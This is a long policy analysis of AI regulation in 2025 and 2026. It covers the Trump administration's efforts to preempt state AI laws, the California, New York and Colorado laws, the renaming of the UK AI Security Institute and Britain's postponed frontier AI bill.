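In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. In the Senate, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Still, the vote ended the idea's momentum in Congress, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom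 wrote in a 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF).

Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That month, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". House leaders hoped to put preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, into the annual defence bill. They could not find enough support, and negotiators left it out of the text they released in early December.

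Trump signed Executive Order 14365 a few days later, on 11 December. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. He also objected that some state laws push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that others regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

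An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump gave federal agencies indirect ways to attack one:

- The attorney general was to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Commerce was also to bar states on that list from part of the money left in the federal broadband programme, namely funds for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states unless they promised not to enforce such laws.
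- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

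The Commerce list would have no legal force of its own. The law firm Baker Botts advised companies to keep complying with state laws already in effect, because only a court could suspend them and a lawsuit might take months or years.

### What the order achieved

The Justice Department met its deadline in January 2026, when Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in a memo, quoted in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, so that AI companies could "be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Other agencies missed theirs. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in April that the list, the broadband rules and the FTC statement were all more than a month late. Commerce had still published neither the list nor the broadband notice on 22 June, according to WLF. Without them, Commerce had no named states to penalise, and the FCC's 90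 days had not begun.

That summer the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would give way "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", and it took comments until 31 July. By then Colorado had already replaced its law. State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission to drop the statement, arguing that it wrongly assumes AI outputs are neutral and reliable to begin with.

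| Instrument | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Justice created it on 9 January |
| Commerce list of "onerous" laws | 11 March 2026 | Still missing on 22 June |
| Broadband condition | 11 March 2026 | Still missing on 22 June |
| FTC statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposal in summer 2026 |
| FCC reporting standard | Start 90 days after the list | On hold in June for lack of a list |
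| Draft law for Congress | None | Four-page framework in March 2026 |

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted some forms of discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a federal court blocked the law three days later. WLF counts this as the task force's first win but notes that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the Justice Department would find them harder without a private plaintiff. The win is also little evidence of whether the constitutional argument is sound, since the state had agreed to pause enforcement before the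 court acted.

In August the department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a case between others (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). By November the department had also created a task force to police AI misuse, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and acts as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

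The White House may have changed more bills by telephoning legislators than through the formal instruments. Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states to alter AI bills it disliked, and called the method "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole". Nobody has published a count of the bills that changed as a result.

### Preemption bills in Congress

The White House sent Congress its framework in March 2026, and several drafts followed. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, most offered some federal role in return for overriding the states. The draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would block state rules aimed specifically at developing AI models, but only for three years. It would not affect general laws or state rules on how people use AI systems. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about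 the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of House members working on AI rejected it as a basis for talks, and the group's co-chair, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced preemption of any kind.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that went further in both directions: it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. In October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that this draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not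 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Months earlier the company had argued that preemption should be narrow, with any ambiguity resolved in favour of the states.

None of these drafts had become law by early December 2026. States had their own reasons to want a federal statute. In *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that 26 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress for one. The office presented the request as a way to protect the public and did not suggest that states were undercutting each other, though states in a regulatory race would also have reason to ask for a common minimum.

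### California and New York

California and New York passed the first American laws aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, about a week after Trump's order, and the act's effective date is 1 January 2027.

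According to Brennen, the California and New York laws both require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report critical safety incidents to regulators. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the order that Trump had revoked, and place their main duties on the largest developers. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives 72 hours. Neither state requires a licence to release a model.

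The best evidence that fear of losing firms shaped California's SB 53 comes from 2024, when the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size rather than by the risk of their use, but he also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. SB 53, passed a year later, kept disclosure requirements but dropped the shutdown requirement.

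So worry about where companies locate may well have made California's rules lighter than they would have been, much like the "political drag" that Vogel and Kagan describe. But Newsom named no rival state, and he was deciding how much to add to existing law. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. California is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies that would gain most from moving to a state with lighter rules, if lighter rules mattered much to them.

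New York softened its law too. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to cut the fines and bring the text closer to California's. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. She kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, whereas a governor competing with California for AI labs would have tried to offer easier terms. Her choice looks more like Magnuson's race to the middle.

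Other states have begun to follow this pattern. Brennen reports that Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill in 2026 that adds yearly audits by outside firms, and that Connecticut adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Congressmen Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York complained to the Commerce Department about their own states' laws, warning that conflicting state laws could undermine American leadership in AI (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026).

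### Colorado's retreat

Colorado did retreat from its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, which never took effect. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the act was the first US law to place broad duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the law from the start. In his signing statement in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office, he worried about its effect on a growing industry and argued that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. According to the National Law Review, he called for revisions that year, before the law was due to take effect.

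Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the law in 2025. At a special session in August, they could not agree on how to divide liability between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them. They therefore postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler notes.

The replacement, SB 26-189, passed in May 2026 by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to ComplianceHub.wiki. Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that it instead requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Not every change favours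 business, since the law voids contract clauses that would let a company pass on liability for its own discriminatory use of these tools.

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry warned that the 2024 law would cause companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. This is the clearest warning about losing firms in the three states' debates over the laws they enacted, but it is more about companies refusing to serve Colorado customers than about companies moving away. A lender in Texas would have had the same duties towards those customers as a lender in Denver. Even so, the threat is more credible in Colorado than in California, because a company gives up far fewer customers by staying away. Investors may also have seen the law as a signal, as Walmart apparently did with right-to-work laws.

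Federal pressure on Colorado came late. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court blocked the old law on 27 April 2026, less than three weeks before Polis signed the new one, so the lawsuit probably helped supporters of the rewrite. They also had their own deadline, because the old law would have applied from 30 June. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working on changes since 2024. The governor wanted revisions, the business lobby demanded them and two years of talks had failed, so Colorado would probably have narrowed the law without federal pressure, though perhaps not by May and perhaps not by as much.

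### Why Washington needed a ban

Opponents in Washington of state AI laws attempted a ten-year ban on them, tried again through the defence bill, and turned to lawsuits and a threat to cut off money. This makes sense only if they expected states to go on adding rules. In a race to the bottom, they could have waited, because each state would hold back from regulating for fear of losing business to its neighbours. Trump's complaint about laws that reach across state borders resembles a description of Vogel's California effect.

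The moratorium was also the wrong remedy for a race to the bottom. Congress can stop states from undercutting each other by setting a national minimum that each may exceed, like the federal environmental standards that Swire wanted to keep. The moratorium would instead have limited how much states could regulate, without requiring them to regulate at all.

This shows what federal officials expected, and they could have been wrong about the states. Competition may also have weakened or prevented some rules, as it perhaps did in California in 2024, even though the total number still grew.

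Data centres are a stricter test, because a state's rules bind only those who build there and a developer can compare many states before starting. States did compete for them, and Brennen notes that for 15 years state laws on data centres did little except grant tax incentives. Yet in the first half of 2026 states enacted 28 data-centre laws, many of which gave them more control over development. Washington state and Maine cut back tax breaks, Oklahoma told utilities to make large users pay the costs they cause, and Idaho limited the water sources data centres may use for cooling. In the worked example's terms, legislators of both parties now saw a higher *h*, largely in the form of rising electricity bills, and accepted some risk to investment to reduce it.

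Defenders of preemption can answer that Washington sought it to compete with foreign rivals and was never worried about competition between states. In Order 14365, Trump described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome rules to win it. On this view, states will regulate too much if Washington leaves them alone, because each state gets the local benefit of its rules but bears only a fraction of the harm if the whole country falls behind China.

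That argument is coherent, but it does not explain the administration's targets well. Colorado's law on hiring and lending and Minnesota's ban on fake nudes do little to slow the training of frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply directly to the companies that compete with Chinese laboratories, yet Trump named neither in the order. The Obernolte–Trahan draft fits the rivalry argument better, because it would override state rules on developing models and spare most rules on using them. But by the summer of 2026, the administration was itself delaying frontier models on national security grounds.

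Another objection is that the states did give way, but to Washington rather than to each other, and there is some evidence for this. Brennen finds that 29 states had enacted AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, although ten of the states that had not were still in session. The number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. Legislators also moved towards subjects that Trump had exempted from his proposed federal law, above all child safety, and 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots. Brennen thinks the order may have encouraged this shift, but grants that those subjects would have drawn attention anyway.

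State broadband funding is poor evidence that the threat to that money drove the decline, because a single state could reverse the pattern. If the threat had worked, states with more money at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States without new AI laws did have more broadband funding on average, $920.9 million against $742.2 million for the others. But Brennen calculates that once California passes an AI law, as observers expected, the averages become $779.6 million for states without new laws and $873.7 million for the others. Telephone calls from the White House may have been more effective, but their effect would not show up in these averages.

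States have also kept enforcing laws not written for AI. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under state laws on unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety tests. States have retreated most clearly from broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, a retreat that Brennen describes as close to total collapse. The White House opposed those laws on ideological grounds, but in Colorado the governor who signed the law and the businesses that would have had to comply with it had already objected.

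## The Paris summit and the renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute

Britain made two changes within a month of Trump's repeal. On 11 February 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, as did the United States. Three days later, it removed the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up the institute in 2023 and presented it to Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Several commentators concluded that Britain was following the United States.

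### From Paris to Munich

The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February followed similar meetings in Britain and South Korea. President Emmanuel Macron used it to advertise France to investors. The day before it opened, he announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, according to Geo News' *France to invest 109bn euros in AI, Macron announces at Paris summit* (2025). Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025) explains that the money was private and that part of it consisted of intentions to invest, including €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) reports that most of the total was for data centres and that the United Arab Emirates would provide €30 billion to €50 billion.

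Macron said the €109 billion AI investment in France was "at the right scale" next to recent announcements in the United States, according to Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*. The Stargate in the headline is a $500 billion American data-centre project backed by OpenAI.

On Tuesday 11 February the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a programme through which the Commission hoped to raise €200 billion of investment. The Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) includes in that total a new €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for developing the most complex models.

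Vice President JD Vance spoke the same day. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", and Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and ensuring that its growth benefits workers. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reprints the passage in which he said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" spread.

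The summit's declaration committed its signatories to "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Sixty national governments, including China's, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union, according to the Law Gazette. The United States and Britain did not. British officials said that they agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little on national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

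Starmer's office denied that it was following the Americans, and BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US." Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave a member of the House of Lords the same reasons in almost the same words. If those reasons were sincere, Britain wanted a text that dealt more firmly with security, while Vance wanted less regulation. In either case, the refusal released no company from any duty, but it harmed Britain's reputation, as Full Fact complained in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

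Governments were plainly competing for investment in Paris, but they did so by offering capital and electricity. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News, describes how Macron promoted France's nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug" and how the French organisers hoped the summit would bring money into European AI. France also signed the declaration, so Macron evidently didn't expect a statement of principles to scare investors away. This makes it harder to argue that Britain refused to sign in order to attract them.

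On 13 February Axios (2025) reported that Britain was about to rename its institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, officially announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February.

### What Kyle changed

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ties the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle gave the institute a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team's subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child abuse. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw AI tools built for that purpose.

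Kyle also narrowed the institute's remit so that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that DSIT would deal with bias elsewhere, through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on checking AI systems before organisations adopt them. He also told her that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which widened the government's scrutiny of AI.

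On the same day, Kyle told Parliament in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is only partly true. According to Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), Sunak had also asked the institute to examine harms to society, and it had invited grant applications on them. Examples included AI that manipulates public opinion and AI that reinforces bias in transport or emergency services.

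The institute also edited its website that week. *The AI Security era has begun*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes Politico's list of the edits. The institute changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare. These edits suggest that the old description did not match the institute's work.

Still, the institute kept studying some social questions. It later published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, which bears directly on the manipulation of public opinion. The clearest loss is therefore research on bias and discrimination.

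The same announcement included the agreement with Anthropic. The company would explore how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies improve public services, and the two sides would share what they learned. The government also planned to use Anthropic's data on how people use Claude at work to adapt its policies on jobs and innovation. Meyer notes that the deal was not exclusive and that neither side mentioned financial terms. The press release contains no promise by Anthropic to invest in Britain and does not exempt the company from any rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities.

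### What stayed the same

Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Meyer doubted this on one important point, because the institute no longer appeared to be studying how people might lose control of advanced AI. The doubt was reasonable on the day, since the press release focused on criminals and hostile states. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that it still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems", meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities. Kyle also warned in his letter to Onwurah that danger might come "from the models themselves".

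Ministers repeated the point. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd's *AI Security Institute* (2025) listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's subjects. In December, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute's role was to build evidence on the risk of losing control of AI.

Better evidence that the institute had not narrowed its work to crime came in November 2026, when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Starmer's successor (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability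 to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The institute also kept testing models. In December 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* covering more than 30 systems it had tested since late 2023 (Werner, 2025, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*). It tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch in 2026. It also followed Kyle's instruction on foreign models, measuring the hacking abilities of two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found these abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

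The institute received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT gets £1.2bn boost to fund cross-department digital priorities*. Later DSIT figures show planned spending of £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a cut of about 9% with no increases for inflation afterwards. These plans tighten the institute's budget, but they do not suggest that ministers wanted to wind it down.

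In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million, equal to half its four-year allocation (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Kyle announced no job cuts, and Hogarth remained chair when the name changed. Narayan (2026) reports in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026. The larger disruption came in July 2026, less than eighteen months after Kyle's letter, when Burnham's new government abolished DSIT, the department Kyle had said would handle bias. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum while a merged business and science department got started.

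### Whether a new name can be deregulation

If deregulation means removing a legal duty, the renaming was not deregulation, because AI companies had the same legal obligations after Kyle's speech as before it. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that "AISI is not a regulator." The institute's access to models before release depends on companies' cooperation, and it cannot make them report incidents or act on its findings.

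The institute's lack of power mattered more as models improved. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords complained in June 2026 that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though the institute had found ways around its safeguards. The member asked for a power to delay or prevent such launches, which the institute had also lacked before it was renamed.

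A change of focus can still weaken future rules, even if it repeals none. A government that stops studying a harm will have less evidence when somebody proposes to regulate it. Meyer reports a similar objection from Birtwistle, who said the narrower remit risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Any such effect would be hard to measure. Responsibility for bias had moved to other programmes, so the loss depends on how much those programmes did.

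Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that officials might give AI systems superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and clear them for military use before they were ready. She wanted the testers insulated from partnerships with industry, but Kyle had just announced one alongside the new name. The UK institute's later findings on Anthropic's models are some evidence that its testers remained willing to report problems.

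Other critics thought the government had been too cautious. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Bhatti complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that Britain was "doubling down" on narrow risks when it should have turned the institute into a centre for putting AI to use.

In a statement to SC UK, the government replied to its critics that the institute's mandate was now "crystal clear" and put it where the public expected it to be. This defence of the new focus fits poorly with Kyle's assurance that the work would not change. Both statements can be true of most of the institute's work, because testing for weapons and hacking risks was already central to it, but neither addresses the complaint about bias.

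### When the government decided

People connect Kyle's announcement with Vance's speech mainly because it came three days later, but the timing proves less than it seems to. Kyle did not say in the press release, the letter or the written statement when he made the decision. Axios appears to have published the first public report of the new name on 13 February, and Kyle had already supplied a comment by then.

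The package as a whole was probably planned before Vance's speech, since officials are unlikely to have negotiated an agreement with Anthropic and arranged a joint team with the Home Office in three days. The speech and the announcement would also have fallen in the same week whatever Vance said, because the dates of both conferences were already set and the Munich Security Conference was an obvious place for a minister to present the institute as a security body.

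A name, though, is easy to change at the last minute. Vance's speech could have led Kyle to add the new name, or to sharpen the sentence about bias, even if the rest was ready. American influence could also have come before the speech. Trump won his election in November 2024, so British officials had months to anticipate what his administration would dislike. A draft from January 2025 with the new name on it would rule out the speech as the cause, but not the election. Only a plan from before the election would be strong evidence against American influence.

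Kyle was thinking about Trump's reaction. Transformer reports that, the weekend before the Munich conference, he told The Times he was confident Trump would not oppose a British law requiring leading laboratories to submit their models for testing. He was therefore still promising more regulation days before he dropped "safety" from the institute's name, which would be odd if he were trying to compete with other countries by deregulating.

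### Why "safety" went

Transformer advised readers to see the change mainly as an attempt to please Trump, and Meyer described Britain as falling "into lockstep" with him. The topics Kyle chose to remove, bias and free speech, are the best support for this reading. They have little to do with each other as research subjects, but both were grievances of Trump's party, and removing ideological bias from AI was one of Vance's four priorities. In his written statement, Kyle also made a point of praising American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

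But Britain was not copying an American name. The US institute still had "safety" in its title at the end of May, and an intermediate plan would have kept the word, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Some in Congress had wanted to drop it earlier, and a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that cleared a committee in 2024 would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". No one has reported that Washington asked for the British change or threatened a penalty without it, so the change looks more like an attempt to stay on good terms with a more powerful government than a response to coercion.

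Transformer also suggests why that might have been sensible for people worried about catastrophic risk. Combining work on bias with work on dangerous capabilities had led Republicans to oppose both, so separating them might protect the work on dangerous capabilities. The institute's later record fits this reading well, since it kept its testing and its work on loss of control, and its partners in Washington no longer had its work on bias to object to.

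The case that Kyle was signalling to investors is weaker. eWeek suggested that the refusal to sign in Paris reinforced Britain's "openness to Silicon Valley investment", and the government presented the new name as part of a plan for growth. There is no sign that any company read such a gesture as a promise of lenient treatment, though one might have. Anthropic, the company named in the announcement, had committed to further work with the institute's testers, and Bhatti, who wanted government to promote AI, saw the renaming as continued caution.

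Labour's own priorities explain much of the package, including the Anthropic agreement and the crime team, without reference to foreign pressure. The government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January, and its wider programme, the Plan for Change, included both growth and national security. These priorities do not explain why the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name, because a safety institute could have done the same work. Accuracy is at best a partial explanation, because "security" describes tests for weapons and hacking well but suits the study of models that escape human control no better than "safety" did.

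Domestic plans therefore probably supplied most of the substance, while the change of government in Washington made the old label and the work on bias inconvenient. None of this evidence concerns firms deciding where to locate. In December 2025 the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*). British ministers kept using the word. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that advancing "the scientific field of AI safety" would give the country better evidence on where advanced AI might lead (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

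## The postponed UK law on frontier AI

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). These are the companies whose models the institute tests. By December 2026 Labour was on its second prime minister and had still not introduced a bill to regulate them.

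There was a practical reason to promise a law, which could have made a voluntary agreement binding. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute this access and asked the next government to identify any that had refused.

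Britain had no frontier AI law to cut, so regulatory competition could only have mattered by discouraging new rules, an effect Vogel and Kagan call "political drag". Evidence of that effect has to come from ministers' reasons for postponing a law.

### The delays of 2025

The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, mentioned legislation on the most powerful AI models but listed no AI bill. On 24 February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Labour sources told the newspaper that the bill, once expected before Christmas, would not appear before the summer. In June the newspaper reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright.

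According to the June report, the original bill would have been short and required companies to give the institute their large models to test. Ministers had held it back partly because they feared that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is the best evidence of regulatory competition in the British case, because it concerns officials' aims and a rule that would have applied directly to the companies they hoped to attract.

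This evidence has weaknesses. The sources were anonymous, and "attractive" could refer to offices, data centres or early product launches. The Guardian's two reports also point to different motives, staying aligned with Washington and attracting companies. Kyle said publicly in the same month as the first report that he was confident Trump would not oppose compulsory testing, so he either did not share his colleagues' worry or kept it to himself.

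The order of events is consistent with American influence but does not prove it. Christmas 2024 fell after Trump's election but before he took office. Ministers may have been waiting to see what he would do, or they may have missed a deadline, as governments often do with unfinished bills.

In public, ministers gave other reasons. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told lawmakers in December 2025 that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the parliamentary session due to start in mid-2026. *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (Hersey, 2025) reports that she preferred laws on particular problems, such as protecting children online. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) treated her remarks as the end of the bill.

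The government gave a more general reason in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, saying that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Under this approach, each industry's existing regulator supervises the AI used in that industry. Ministers had written to 19 regulators in January asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

The argument that AI should be regulated at the point of use is a reasonable objection to a general AI act covering everything from hiring software to medical scanners. It does less to explain why Labour dropped a law on a handful of developers. A model that helps people break into computer systems is dangerous whatever industry its users work in, and no single industry's regulator can ask the model's developer to test it.

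### The bid for investment

While it delayed the law, the government was trying hard to attract AI companies and their investment to Britain. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted its recommendations. Two weeks later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that this "bold new AI blueprint" would accelerate growth. He also mentioned the government's steps on AI safety, and presented growth and safety as compatible.

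The plan's best-known measure was AI growth zones, areas where the government would make it easier to get planning permission and electricity for data centres. The UK is using these zones to compete for investment, because a company can build its data centre in another country. But a frontier AI law of the kind Labour had promised would not have applied to a company merely because it built in a growth zone.

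In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the UK and US governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. Alongside it, American technology companies announced plans to invest £31 billion in Britain over several years, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

The United States suspended the deal that December, reportedly over other trade matters, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The suspension did not cancel the companies' projects, but it does show how little protection Britain had gained by not passing an AI law. If holding off on the law was Britain's side of a bargain, the United States suspended the deal even though Britain had kept its side.

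No published document makes any of this investment depend on dropping the law, though some come close to linking the two. In his plan, Clifford called Britain's existing approach to regulation a strength compared with more heavily regulated places and urged ministers to preserve it. The Tech Prosperity Deal aimed to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy, though it also provided for the two countries' AI institutes to work together. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, a January 2026 letter to regulators, Kendall and Kyle (2026) described a regulatory environment that "actively supports investment, innovation and productivity" as central to the government's plans for growth.

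These documents show that ministers considered regulation and investment together. None estimates how much investment a testing law would have driven away, or records a company asking for the law to be withdrawn. Clifford's plan also predates Trump's repeal of the Biden order by a week, and it addressed the slow growth that Britain had had for years. Ministers would probably have wanted the data centres whoever was US president.

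### How Britain lost access without passing a law

In June 2026 ministers saw a different danger when US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models cut off Britain too. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to a paper announced by the University of Surrey, users in allied countries lost access without warning and did not regain it until the controls ended on 1 July.

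Britain had done nothing to provoke this. It had no law on frontier AI and, like the United States, had refused to sign the Paris declaration. In an opinion piece on a Conservative website, *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, Holly (2026) reports that Keir Starmer asked Trump to put Britain on a list of countries with approved access and that Trump turned him down.

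Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that by August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of the economic and security consequences of losing access to frontier models again. The University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts, which is a different remedy from keeping regulation light.

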